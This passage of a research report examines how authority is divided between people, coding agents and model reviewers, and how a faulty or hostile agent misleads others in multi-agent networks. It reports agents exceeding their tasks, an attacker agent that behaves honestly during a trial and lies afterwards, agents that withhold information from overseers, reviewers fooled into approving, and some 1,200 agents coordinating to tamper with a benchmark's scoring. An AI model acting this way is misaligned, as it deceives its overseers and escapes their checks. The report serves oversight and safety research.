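| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Participants using various interfaces | Followed it 56–65% of the time |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | Teams whose first answer was right, when the AIs agreed on a wrong one | Switched to the wrong answer a little over 10% of the time |

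The tutoring figures include people who would have been wrong even without advice, so they overstate the AI's effect. But a comparison group that saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions. Professional experience helped by less than ten percentage points.

The last row is much lower because those teams already had the right answer. Someone who asks a question on a forum usually doesn't have it, so the higher figures are probably a better guide to what happened at Meta. They may still be too high for engineers, who know their own systems and have more to lose than someone solving puzzles for a study. None of these experiments tested people changing a live system.

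If engineers did accept wrong recommendations four times out of five, taking away an agent's power to delete things would prevent only one bad deletion in five. Telling them to be more sceptical might not help much either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

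### An agent that can only read

By August 2026, the team that runs Kiro's own servers was using an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team gave the agent read-only access to AWS accounts. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool use. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer had to decide what to do.

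The team manages capability as well as access. It uses the strongest available model to lead each investigation and puts the most ambiguous questions to models from three providers. If the models disagree, the agent gathers more evidence. Every claim in a diagnosis links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check the evidence. Somarouthu writes that the engineer replied to the Sunday diagnosis with a single sentence. An engineer who answers that briefly in the middle of the night may be relying heavily on the agent's judgment, whatever its permissions are.

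In December 2026, AWS previewed a way to give each agent its own identity, separate from its operator's, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). An agent like Kiro could then have narrower permissions than the engineer using it. This would not have prevented the incident at Meta, where the agent needed only permission to post on a forum.

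## Approval chains in three coding agents

Amazon's engineers normally needed a second person's approval before changing a live system, but those using Kiro did not ask for it. An approval chain protects a firm only if the agent can't get the same result without the approver and the approver makes a real decision. The second condition is harder to check.

Coding agents are useful for studying both conditions because their makers publish the permission settings and have begun to publish how users respond to requests. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured what the settings allow in OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

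### Which groups can bring about an outcome

The method starts from a list of 599 outcomes rather than from tools. Examples include deleting a file outside the project folder and reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, the researchers looked for groups of participants who can bring it about together. A participant may be the user, the agent doing the work (the assistant), or another model that reviews the agent's requests. A group counts only if it needs every member, so participants get no credit for joining a group that could produce the outcome without them.

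Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank that owes a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, nobody in the system can pay the client. If the handler has direct access, the handler can pay alone. In a third version, the handler can only request the payment, and a payment reviewer has to approve it. In the last row of the table, two handlers can each pay directly.

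| Arrangement | Smallest groups that can pay | Share of outcomes within reach | Participants needed | Handler's own authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment access | None | 0 | – | 0 |
| Direct access | The handler | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access only with a reviewer | The handler and the reviewer together | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two handlers with direct access | Either handler | 1 | 1 | 1 each |

The last three columns are the study's three measures, applied to a list with a single outcome. For a list of *N* outcomes, of which the system can bring about *R*, the definitions are:

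- System authority is the share of outcomes within reach, *R*/*N*.
- Authority separation is the average number of participants needed, Σ *m*(*x*)/*R*. Here *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome *x*, and the sum covers only the outcomes within reach.
- Principal authority is what one participant *p* holds, (1/*N*) Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*). Here *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest group for *x* that needs *p*. An outcome that *p* can't help to bring about adds zero.

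In Codex's Ask mode, the agent needs the user's approval for actions beyond certain limits. It can bring about 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user, but it cannot bring about the other two. Each outcome it can bring about alone counts as 1 and each shared outcome counts as a half, so the agent's authority is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764 and the user's is (279/2)/599 = 0.233.

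### What the settings change

Chen and colleagues compared 13 configurations by inspecting source code and running the operations in simulated environments.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach (of 599) | Outcomes one participant can bring about alone | Average participants needed | Assistant's own authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.47 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
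| OpenCode Build, OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 2.84 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.69 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 2.67 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo with model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 1.99 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 | 0.121 |
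| Gemini Plan with model reviewer | 76 | 11 | 1.95 | 0.071 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to those possible in Ask mode, changing a password and activating a group membership. But the 279 outcomes that needed the user's approval in Ask no longer do, so the share Codex can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%. If the model is the same in both modes, the whole difference comes from its position.

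OpenCode has a Build mode for doing work and a Plan mode for planning it. The main agent may not edit files in the ordinary way in Plan mode, but the same 537 outcomes are possible in both modes, and a single agent can bring about every one of them. Gemini's Plan mode removes the tool for running commands, which cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Gemini's optional model reviewer adds a participant without removing any outcomes, but it reduces the number of outcomes the assistant can bring about alone. The reduction is largest in Yolo mode, which almost never asks the user for permission. In that mode, adding the reviewer lowers the number from 545 to the 11 outcomes that are complete before the review happens.

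The averages count every outcome equally, so a high average can include a dangerous outcome that needs no approver. For example, if nine of ten outcomes are harmless and need an approver, while the tenth is deleting the customer database and needs none, the average number of participants is 1.9. The researchers may also have missed ways of reaching some outcomes, in which case the systems can do more, with fewer participants, than the table shows. The figures apply to particular versions of the three products from the summer of 2026.

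Like Heat-ray and Parisel's influence graph, the measures leave out capability. An outcome counts as reachable if the system's rules permit it, even if the model is not capable of bringing it about.

### Duplicated and divided authority

Adding a second agent can increase a firm's risk instead of providing a check. Suppose each participant in the bank has a 1% chance of going wrong on a given day, independently of the other. If the second participant is another handler with direct access, the chance that at least one of them makes a bad payment is about 2%. If the second is a payment reviewer, and a bad payment requires both to go wrong, the chance is 0.01%.

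Adding a second handler duplicates the first handler's authority, so the first handler's score in the measures above stays at 1. Requiring a reviewer divides that authority and lowers the score to a half. Separation of duties depends on dividing authority, so simply adding agents is not enough.

Many of the extra agents in the three products have the same score as the main agent. Codex can start further agents, which inherit the main agent's permissions and score the same. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking around a codebase, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent. Gemini's extra agents vary more. Its Generalist matches the main agent in the modes where it is available, its Investigator scores 0.115 without the model reviewer, and its help agent scores zero. A security team therefore can't infer an agent's authority from its name.

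In Codex's Auto mode, a model reviewer replaces the user as approver. The system-wide figures are the same as in Ask mode, but the reviewer can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself, most of which only involve reading. Its authority is (134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457, about twice the user's in Ask mode.

### Formal and real authority

These measures do not distinguish a reviewer who reads every request from one who approves everything without looking. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves when they tested what each system could do.

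*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's top executives may have the right to reject a division's project but approve it because the division knows far more about it. The division then has real authority without formal authority. Deferring to the division can be sensible if its aims are close enough to the executives' own, because overruling it blindly could leave them with something worse.

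The distinction between formal and real authority fits AI agents well because they often write the proposals that people approve. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by selecting the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep formal sign-off.

### How often users approve

Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to measure real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. Users rarely overrule Anthropic's coding agent. They approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave the figure as 93%.

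A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because most requests may be harmless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and someone who never looks approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, yet rejected 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior can have a good deal of control without ever overruling anyone, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may not make the proposal.

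Developers' own accounts suggest that they approve at least some requests automatically. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But most said they look harder at some requests, and 77% said they do so when a request would write or delete something or raise the agent's privileges.

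Some users give up the decision altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files contributed to 31 reports. Those users still had the formal authority to approve or refuse, but little information on which to base the decision.

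### A dangerous request among the routine ones

To test whether approvers can tell good requests from bad ones, Anthropic had an outside firm run sessions in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the model reviewer in its "auto mode," which decides on requests in the user's place.

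| | Model reviewer blocked it | Model reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model reviewer stopped 89.0%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model reviewer stopped alone, raising the share to 89.6%. By the earlier measures, this change would look like a substantial safeguard because it raises the number of participants from two to three.

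The testers may have been less careful than developers usually are. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so losing a file would have mattered little to them. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the test setting alone does not easily explain why the testers got worse during the sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model reviewer's rate did not fall.

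Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

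People make better decisions when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time.

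This experiment used only 18 requests in plain language, whereas a developer may see hundreds of technical commands. The requested actions were also less dangerous than the ones Anthropic planted, and some were arguably helpful. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read their bank transactions.

Setting rules in advance didn't make people stricter. Yan let another group set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule, they could always allow the action, never allow it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. The groups were not perfectly comparable, since Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later. People in all the groups felt about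 equally in control, which suggests that a firm can't find out whether its approval chain works by asking the approvers.

Plans may get more scrutiny than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than an isolated command, and rejecting it early saves work. However, a user may reject a safe plan just because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch danger.

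### How a better-informed agent gains authority

Aghion and Tirole explain why a manager might check a capable subordinate less. In their model, the manager and the subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The manager succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

If the manager succeeds, she picks her preferred project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate succeeds, it proposes the project it prefers and she approves it, which gives her α*B* on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, is higher when their aims are closer. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. Investigating costs the manager *g*(*E*), so her expected gain is

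*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

She does best to investigate until the benefit of a little more investigation equals its cost:

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side shrinks as *e* rises, because her own investigation adds less when the subordinate probably already has a good proposal. She therefore investigates less. The subordinate gets its way when it is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

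In the original model, the subordinate decides how hard to investigate. For an AI agent, *e* can instead represent the agent's capability at the task, which the manager takes as given. For example, if *B* is 1, α is 0.8 and the cost of investigating is *E*²/2, then *E* = 1 − 0.8*e*.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is informed (*e*) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance that the manager is informed (*E*) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
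| Chance that the agent gets its way | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Manager's expected gain if α is 0.8, as she believes | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Manager's expected gain if the agent's proposals are actually worthless to her | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The stronger agent is three times as likely as the weaker one to be informed but nine times as likely to get its way. The extra factor of three comes from the manager, who is uninformed 60% of the time with the stronger agent and 20% with the weaker one. Both agents have the same formal place in the approval chain, and she can overrule either, but the stronger agent's capability has increased its influence by weakening her check on it.

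This benefits the manager as long as she is right about the agent's aims, raising her expected gain from 0.52 to 0.68. If the agent's proposals are worthless to her and she hasn't noticed, she would be better off with the weaker agent because she would rely on it less. A firm that reduces its checks after a year of good proposals should therefore be fairly confident that the next model has the same aims as the last one.

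A capable agent with its own aims may also have less reason to keep its superior informed. Let β be the share of its best possible benefit that the subordinate can expect when the superior gets her preferred project. In the model, the subordinate gains by sharing information that makes the superior's investigation easier only if β is greater than *e*. If β is 0.5, the weaker agent in the table would share what it knows and the stronger one would withhold it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly inferred from Aghion and Tirole's work that a strategic AI's beliefs about what a person knows may affect its incentive to share information. An agent with no stake in which project is chosen would not have this incentive to stay silent.

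The model fits permission requests imperfectly. It describes people searching for the best project when neither knows which it is. A developer already knows that she doesn't want her database deleted and only needs to work out whether a command would delete it. Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in supervising less, because a human subordinate shows more initiative when the boss seldom interferes. An AI agent probably doesn't need that encouragement, so a firm that supervises it less may give up control without getting much in return.

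In their analysis, superiors approve more proposals blindly when they have many subordinates or little time. A developer running several agents can easily have both problems. One developer told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

### Making it easier to check

A firm could try to keep its reviewers alert by giving them a less reliable agent. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans found in their model that an organization may do better to invest less in the AI's reliability if it wants a person to put effort into learning about a decision. But the firm would then have to accept more mistakes from the agent.

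It could instead make checking easier. If the manager's cost of investigating in the example falls by half, to *E*²/4, her chance of being informed about the stronger agent's project returns to 0.80, and the agent's chance of getting its way drops from 0.45 to 0.15. Stating the consequences of each request in plain language could have this effect, as could having a model read the requests first.

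When a model reviews an agent's actions, the reviewer's capability matters as well as the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and at judging what the user intended. A model reviewer can also save a person's attention for the difficult cases. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have required a person's approval in the manual mode. The model reviewer rejected seven of these. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and had to ask the user in the other three.

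The reviewer's decisions also depend on what it sees. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before the reviewer reads a request, so that the agent can't talk it into approving. In tests, showing the reviewer these explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions made it worse at catching actions that went too far. Even without that information, it missed 17% of 52 real examples of such actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

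OpenAI warns that its reviewer is not a defense against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model might make a harmful request look harmless. A more capable agent would presumably be better at disguising such requests.

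## Faulty agents at the centre and the edge of a network

An agent's messages may go to other agents instead of people. If one agent in a team is wrong or works for an attacker, the damage depends partly on how many of the others believe it. Leavitt saw a confused student at the hub mislead the whole group, but he couldn't put the same student, just as confused, at the rim to see what would change. Researchers can make that comparison with language models by giving the same faulty instructions to copies of one model in different positions.

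### One attacker in three places

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with groups of six agents. Five were honest, and the sixth was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own opinion. This attacker was the hub of a star, one of the star's five leaves, or a member of a group in which everyone could message everyone else.

The agents first answered 200 multiple-choice questions alone and then discussed them for ten rounds. Half the questions tested common sense, and half asked which software tool best suited a request. The researchers tested six models, running all six agents on the same model each time. They kept only the questions that every honest agent got right without an attacker, and measured how often the attacker turned an honest agent's right answer into a wrong one.

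| Model used for all six agents | Attacker at the hub | Everyone linked | Attacker at a leaf | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 67% | 59% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% | 65% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68% | 20% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58% | 9% | 8% | 25% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% | 23% |
| Average | 65% | 33% | 24% | |

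Moving the attacker from a leaf to the hub raised its success rate by 41 percentage points on average. The gap between the most and least easily swayed models was slightly larger, at 46 points. So position and model mattered about equally here, although other models or networks could easily change that.

The effect of position also depended on the model. Among GPT-5 mini agents, the attacker was more than 13 times as successful at the hub as at a leaf. Among Ministral agents, it was only 1.4 times as successful, because those agents gave in to it nearly everywhere. An attacker at a leaf among Ministral agents was more successful than one at the hub among MiniMax agents.

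These differences between models don't measure the attacker's capability, because changing the model changed the five listeners too. Ministral, the smallest model, was the easiest to sway, but Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as easy. The attacker's success also depended on the honest agents' instructions. At the hub, its average success rate was 80% when those agents were instructed to be highly agreeable and 51% when they were instructed to be moderately agreeable.

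### Opinions as repeated averages

A simple model of human opinion explains much of the hub's advantage. In Morris DeGroot's version, from 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own view and their neighbours' views. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an attachment to one's first opinion. Abedini and colleagues write the model as

*b*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = γ*s*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − γ)[α*b*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) + (1 − α) Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>(*t*)]

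Here *b*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is agent *i*'s confidence in an answer after round *t*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is its confidence before the discussion. The weights *w*<sub>ij</sub>, which add up to 1, show how agent *i* divides its attention among its neighbours. The number α is the weight on the agent's own current view, and γ is its attachment to its first opinion. Setting γ to zero gives DeGroot's version.

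Suppose a star network has a hub and three leaves. One agent is an attacker that is always 100% confident in a wrong answer, and the three honest agents start with 0% confidence in it. With γ = 0 and α = 1/2, an honest agent's new view is halfway between its old view and the average of its neighbours' views.

If the attacker is the hub, each leaf receives messages only from the attacker. The leaf's confidence in the wrong answer rises to 50% after one round and 75% after two.

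If the attacker is a leaf, the honest hub receives 100% from one leaf and 0% from the other two, an average of 33%. The hub moves halfway to that average, to 17%. The two honest leaves stay at 0% because the hub was still at 0% when they received its value. In the second round, the hub moves from 17% to 25%, and the honest leaves move halfway towards the hub's 17%, to 8%.

The table gives the average confidence of the three honest agents. For the last column, these agents put 20% of their weight on their first opinion in every round and divide the rest equally between their current view and their neighbours' views.

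| Attacker's place | After round 1 | After round 2 | Long run, no attachment to first opinion | Long run, 20% weight on first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 50% | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| Everyone linked | 17% | 31% | 100% | 40% |
| Leaf | 6% | 14% | 100% | 25% |

In DeGroot's version, an attacker that never changes its opinion eventually brings every other agent to that opinion from any position, so position affects only the speed. If honest agents still give some weight to their initial opinions, position also affects their final opinions. The last column is close to the average rates in the experiment, but partly by luck, since other weights would give different numbers.

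The model also predicts that adding honest agents does little to weaken a hostile hub. In a star with 100 leaves, a hostile hub would still bring the others to 67% in the long run, whereas a hostile leaf would bring them to less than 1%. In the experiments, increasing the group from four agents to eight generally helped, but it helped least when the attacker was at the hub.

The agents wrote arguments, read one another's and reported their confidence. Although they did not calculate averages, the Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 85–98% of the variation in those reports, depending on the language model and the task. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to the discussion up to round seven, it accounted for 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

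An attacker at a leaf needs the hub to pass on its error. In one discussion, Gemini 3 Flash agents had to decide which tool could send a text message, and all five honest agents at first chose "SMS_v2". The attacker, at a leaf, argued that this name was a decoy and that the real tool was "petFood". The hub changed its answer in the first round, and the other four changed theirs in the second. They still agreed on petFood at the end.

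### When the other agents don't know better

The honest agents in those experiments began with the right answer. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error that the other agents had less reason to doubt, an outdated notice about moving a data source. They built star-shaped teams with LangGraph and CrewAI, two popular frameworks for connecting agents, and gave the notice to either the supervisor at the hub or one of the workers. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated the notice or relied on it.

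In both frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the error started at the hub. When it started at a leaf, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues do not report how many runs this test included or which model the agents used, so the difference between the two frameworks may not mean much.

Linking all the agents together gave no protection in a related test of AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks where all the agents share one conversation. The notice spread to every agent within about three steps. This seems to contradict the middle column of the first table, where fully linked groups resisted much better than stars with a hostile hub. The results probably differ because honest agents help only if they know something that contradicts the error. In the averaging model, attachment to a first opinion likewise protects an agent only if it started with one.

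Wording can matter as much as position. In a third test, Xie and colleagues sent each team one malicious message and checked whether the false claim appeared in its final work, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. When the message stated the claim plainly, it appeared in at most 12% of the final work in either of the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. When the message presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it appeared in 98–100% in LangGraph but only 32–52% in CrewAI. Both frameworks have a hub and leaves, so no one could have predicted the gap from a diagram of the network. Xie and colleagues attribute it to how the two frameworks coordinate agents and route messages.

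### Many conversations, one gatekeeper or the last word

The hub of a star network has many links and controls what every other agent hears, but in a larger network an agent can have many links without controlling anyone's access to information. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated populations of 10,000 agents.

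Their agents met in pairs, and each chose one of two words, trying to match its partner based on its memory of its last five conversations. Running live models would have been too expensive, so the researchers used response probabilities that earlier work had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Once a population had settled on one word, they introduced committed agents that always used the other. They then found the smallest share of committed agents that made the whole population switch in at least half of 200 runs.

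| Where the committed agents were | Median share needed, very uneven network | Median share needed, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the uneven network of 10,000 agents, an attacker would need about 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 chosen at random or 3,490 at the edge. Placement mattered much less when all the agents had a similar number of links.

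The number of conversations explains nearly all of this difference. In the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16% of the places in all conversations, as many as a random 16% of agents would. The least-connected 35% have four or five links each and fill 16–18% of the places. In the typical case, the committed agents tip the population when they fill about one place in six, wherever they are in the network. Their influence comes from what Freeman called activity, whereas the hub of a star also controls communication.

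A third kind of advantage comes from being near the final decision. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, gave teams of five agents 1,000 cases from each of three datasets. The agents predicted whether people would earn more than $50,000, commit another crime or return to hospital. The researchers replaced selected answers with biased ones, always "true" for men and "false" for women, and added a sexist justification. They ran each setup five times and counted how many later decisions differed from a matching run without the bias.

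In the star, the hub answered first, the leaves responded to it, and the hub made the final decision. With the model Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's first answer changed about 22% of its final decisions. Replacing the answers of one to three leaves changed almost none, and replacing all four changed about 13.5%, so the hub's first answer had more influence than all four leaves' answers together. A leaf hears only the hub and can't check the hub's answer against another agent's, while the hub can compare the leaves' answers with each other.

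The researchers also tested a chain, a cycle (a chain whose last agent reports back to the first), a fully linked group, and a mesh in which each agent heard three others. The chain and the cycle were the most sensitive. In the fully linked group, replacing four of the five answers changed only about 12% of Qwen3-8B's later decisions.

In a chain, the middle agent has the highest betweenness, but the bias had its greatest effect near the end. With Gemma-4-26B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions, while replacing the fourth agent's answer changed 30%. The fourth agent answered immediately before the fifth, which made the final decision, so no agent between them could reduce the effect of the error.

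### Models that depart from the pattern

Some models hardly fit the general pattern of the simulated populations. For six of nine word pairs, between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to make a Llama population abandon the word that was less natural for the model. Because so few were needed, their position made little difference. For two other pairs, the population abandoned the established word even without committed agents. By contrast, a few populations with other models or words switched only when every agent was committed.

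The choice of language model could also matter more than placement. When committed agents were placed at random in the uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to displace the less natural word ranged from 0.1% for Llama to 19% for Phi-4. Displacing the more natural word took a larger share for every model, from 15% for GPT-4o to 37% for QwQ.

More agreeable agents were sometimes harder to mislead. In Abedini and colleagues' fully linked groups, highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents gave in to the attacker about 3% of the time, compared with about 16% for moderately agreeable ones. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern. A likely explanation is that an agreeable agent linked to everyone also gives in to the four honest agents.

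Chataigner and colleagues found that models differed in both the direction and the size of their response. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the bias. Gemma-4-26B moved away from it in the chain and the cycle, while Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in the chain without consistently moving toward or away from the bias. All of these count as influence, because an attacker can change a decision without producing the intended result. Auditors who looked only for sexist outcomes could miss some of the changes.

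The bias sometimes had more effect when it passed through an intermediary. In the cycle, Qwen3-8B changed about 14% of its final decisions when the biased answer came directly from the fifth agent, and about 28% when the bias started with the fourth agent and the fifth passed it on. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the final agent can recognize open sexism but misses it after another agent has paraphrased it. If so, an extra agent between a faulty source and the decision could increase the danger.

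### Checking the hub and rationing trust

If errors from hubs do more harm, checking hubs first should save effort. Xie and colleagues tested this with software that broke messages into separate claims and blocked any that contradicted facts it had already confirmed. They tried three rules for handling uncertain claims.

| Rule for uncertain claims | Runs without an infected final result | Tokens per usable, uninfected result |
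|---|---|---|
| Pass them on with a warning | 89% | 21,227 |
| Verify those from hubs | 93% | 30,844 |
| Verify all of them | 94% | 57,610 |

Verifying claims from every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as verifying only those from hubs, and it prevented few additional infections. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, so their number is a rough measure of cost.

Abedini and colleagues instead told agents how far to trust one another. Trust is part of an agent's position in the communication network. The researchers scored the agents on ten trial questions and showed them the scores during later discussions. Among GPT-OSS agents, this cut the attacker's average success rate from 9% to 2%.

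However, an attacker that answered the trial questions honestly and then began to lie succeeded 95% of the time. The others followed it because of its good score. Continuing to check a random fifth of the later questions brought the rate down to 15%, still higher than with no scores. This attacker knew when the trial was under way, which is a worst case. But firms often give new software a trial period, and an agent may be able to tell when it is in one.

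### From test networks to an orchestrator

Many deployed systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Abedini and colleagues note that such systems are often star-shaped and conclude that they have a smaller safety margin than fully connected ones. Of the test networks, the LangGraph and CrewAI teams most resemble these systems, because a supervisor or manager directed workers with different roles.

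The other experiments probably understate the harm a faulty worker can do. Their agents all answered the same question, so the hub could compare one leaf with several others. An orchestrator usually divides a job into parts and may have only one source for each. If only one worker has read a contract, the orchestrator can't check that worker's account against another. In the averaging example, a hub that listened only to the attacking leaf would reach 50% confidence after one round instead of 17%.

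However, deployed agents can often check a claim instead of arguing about it. An agent that doubts that petFood sends text messages could try it. The experiments also fixed who could talk to whom, whereas a deployed orchestrator can stop consulting a worker that keeps making mistakes. Agents may also find new contacts and form large groups, which a fixed star of six agents models poorly. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while coordinating to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

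The researchers also chose which agent would fail. In a real system, workers that read websites and incoming email probably encounter more planted instructions than the orchestrator does. Even if all six agents in Abedini and colleagues' star were equally likely to turn hostile, the five leaves would account for nearly two-thirds of the expected damage (5 × 24% = 120%, compared with 65% for the hub). The orchestrator deserves more protection than any single worker, but a firm that protected only the orchestrator would leave most of this risk in place.

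## Experiments that vary both the model and its place

Abedini and colleagues always changed the attacker's model and its listeners' model together. A few experiments change the model and its place separately, which comes closer to the ideal comparison of two models in two jobs.

### Four defenders and an auction

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) built a simulated game in which four defenders guard a region against two or four intruders. Language models make the decisions for both sides once per second. A defender can chase an intruder, hold one of four stations around the region or scout for unseen intruders. Catching an intruder destroys it but puts the defender out of action. The researchers count a breach if an intruder enters the region within 40 seconds.

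In one version of the game, the defenders divide the work by auction. Each defender calculates a bid for every task it could do, equal to the task's value minus its cost, and the auction gives each task to one defender. The researchers varied how much the language model could change these bids. They call this the model's authority, and this report counts it as part of the model's position.

At low authority, the model picks one of four ready-made profiles, gives each known intruder a low, medium or high priority, and names up to three preferred tasks. At high authority, it sets 12 numbers in the bidding formula directly, along with a multiplier from 0 to 2 for each intruder. The value of chasing an intruder is

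ρ(*w*<sub>T</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>π*UO*)

Here ρ is the multiplier and π is the priority (0.5, 1 or 2). *U* and *O* are scores of up to 1 for the intruder's urgency and the chance of catching it in time. The weights *w*<sub>T</sub> and *w*<sub>E</sub> are normally 1.2 and 1.

Suppose *U* times *O* is 0.6. At low authority, ρ stays at 1, so chasing an intruder is worth 2.4 if its priority is high and 1.5 if it is low. Holding a station is normally worth 0.55 at most, so a defender usually chases even a low-priority intruder. At high authority, the model can set ρ to zero, which makes the chase worthless.

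The researchers compared Google's low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with OpenAI's considerably stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The intruders always used Flash-Lite. When the defenders used it too, intruders got through in 15% of episodes at low authority and 53% at high authority, a difference of 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 30 to 45) across games with two and four intruders and four kinds of communication network.

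### A two-by-two table with an empty cell

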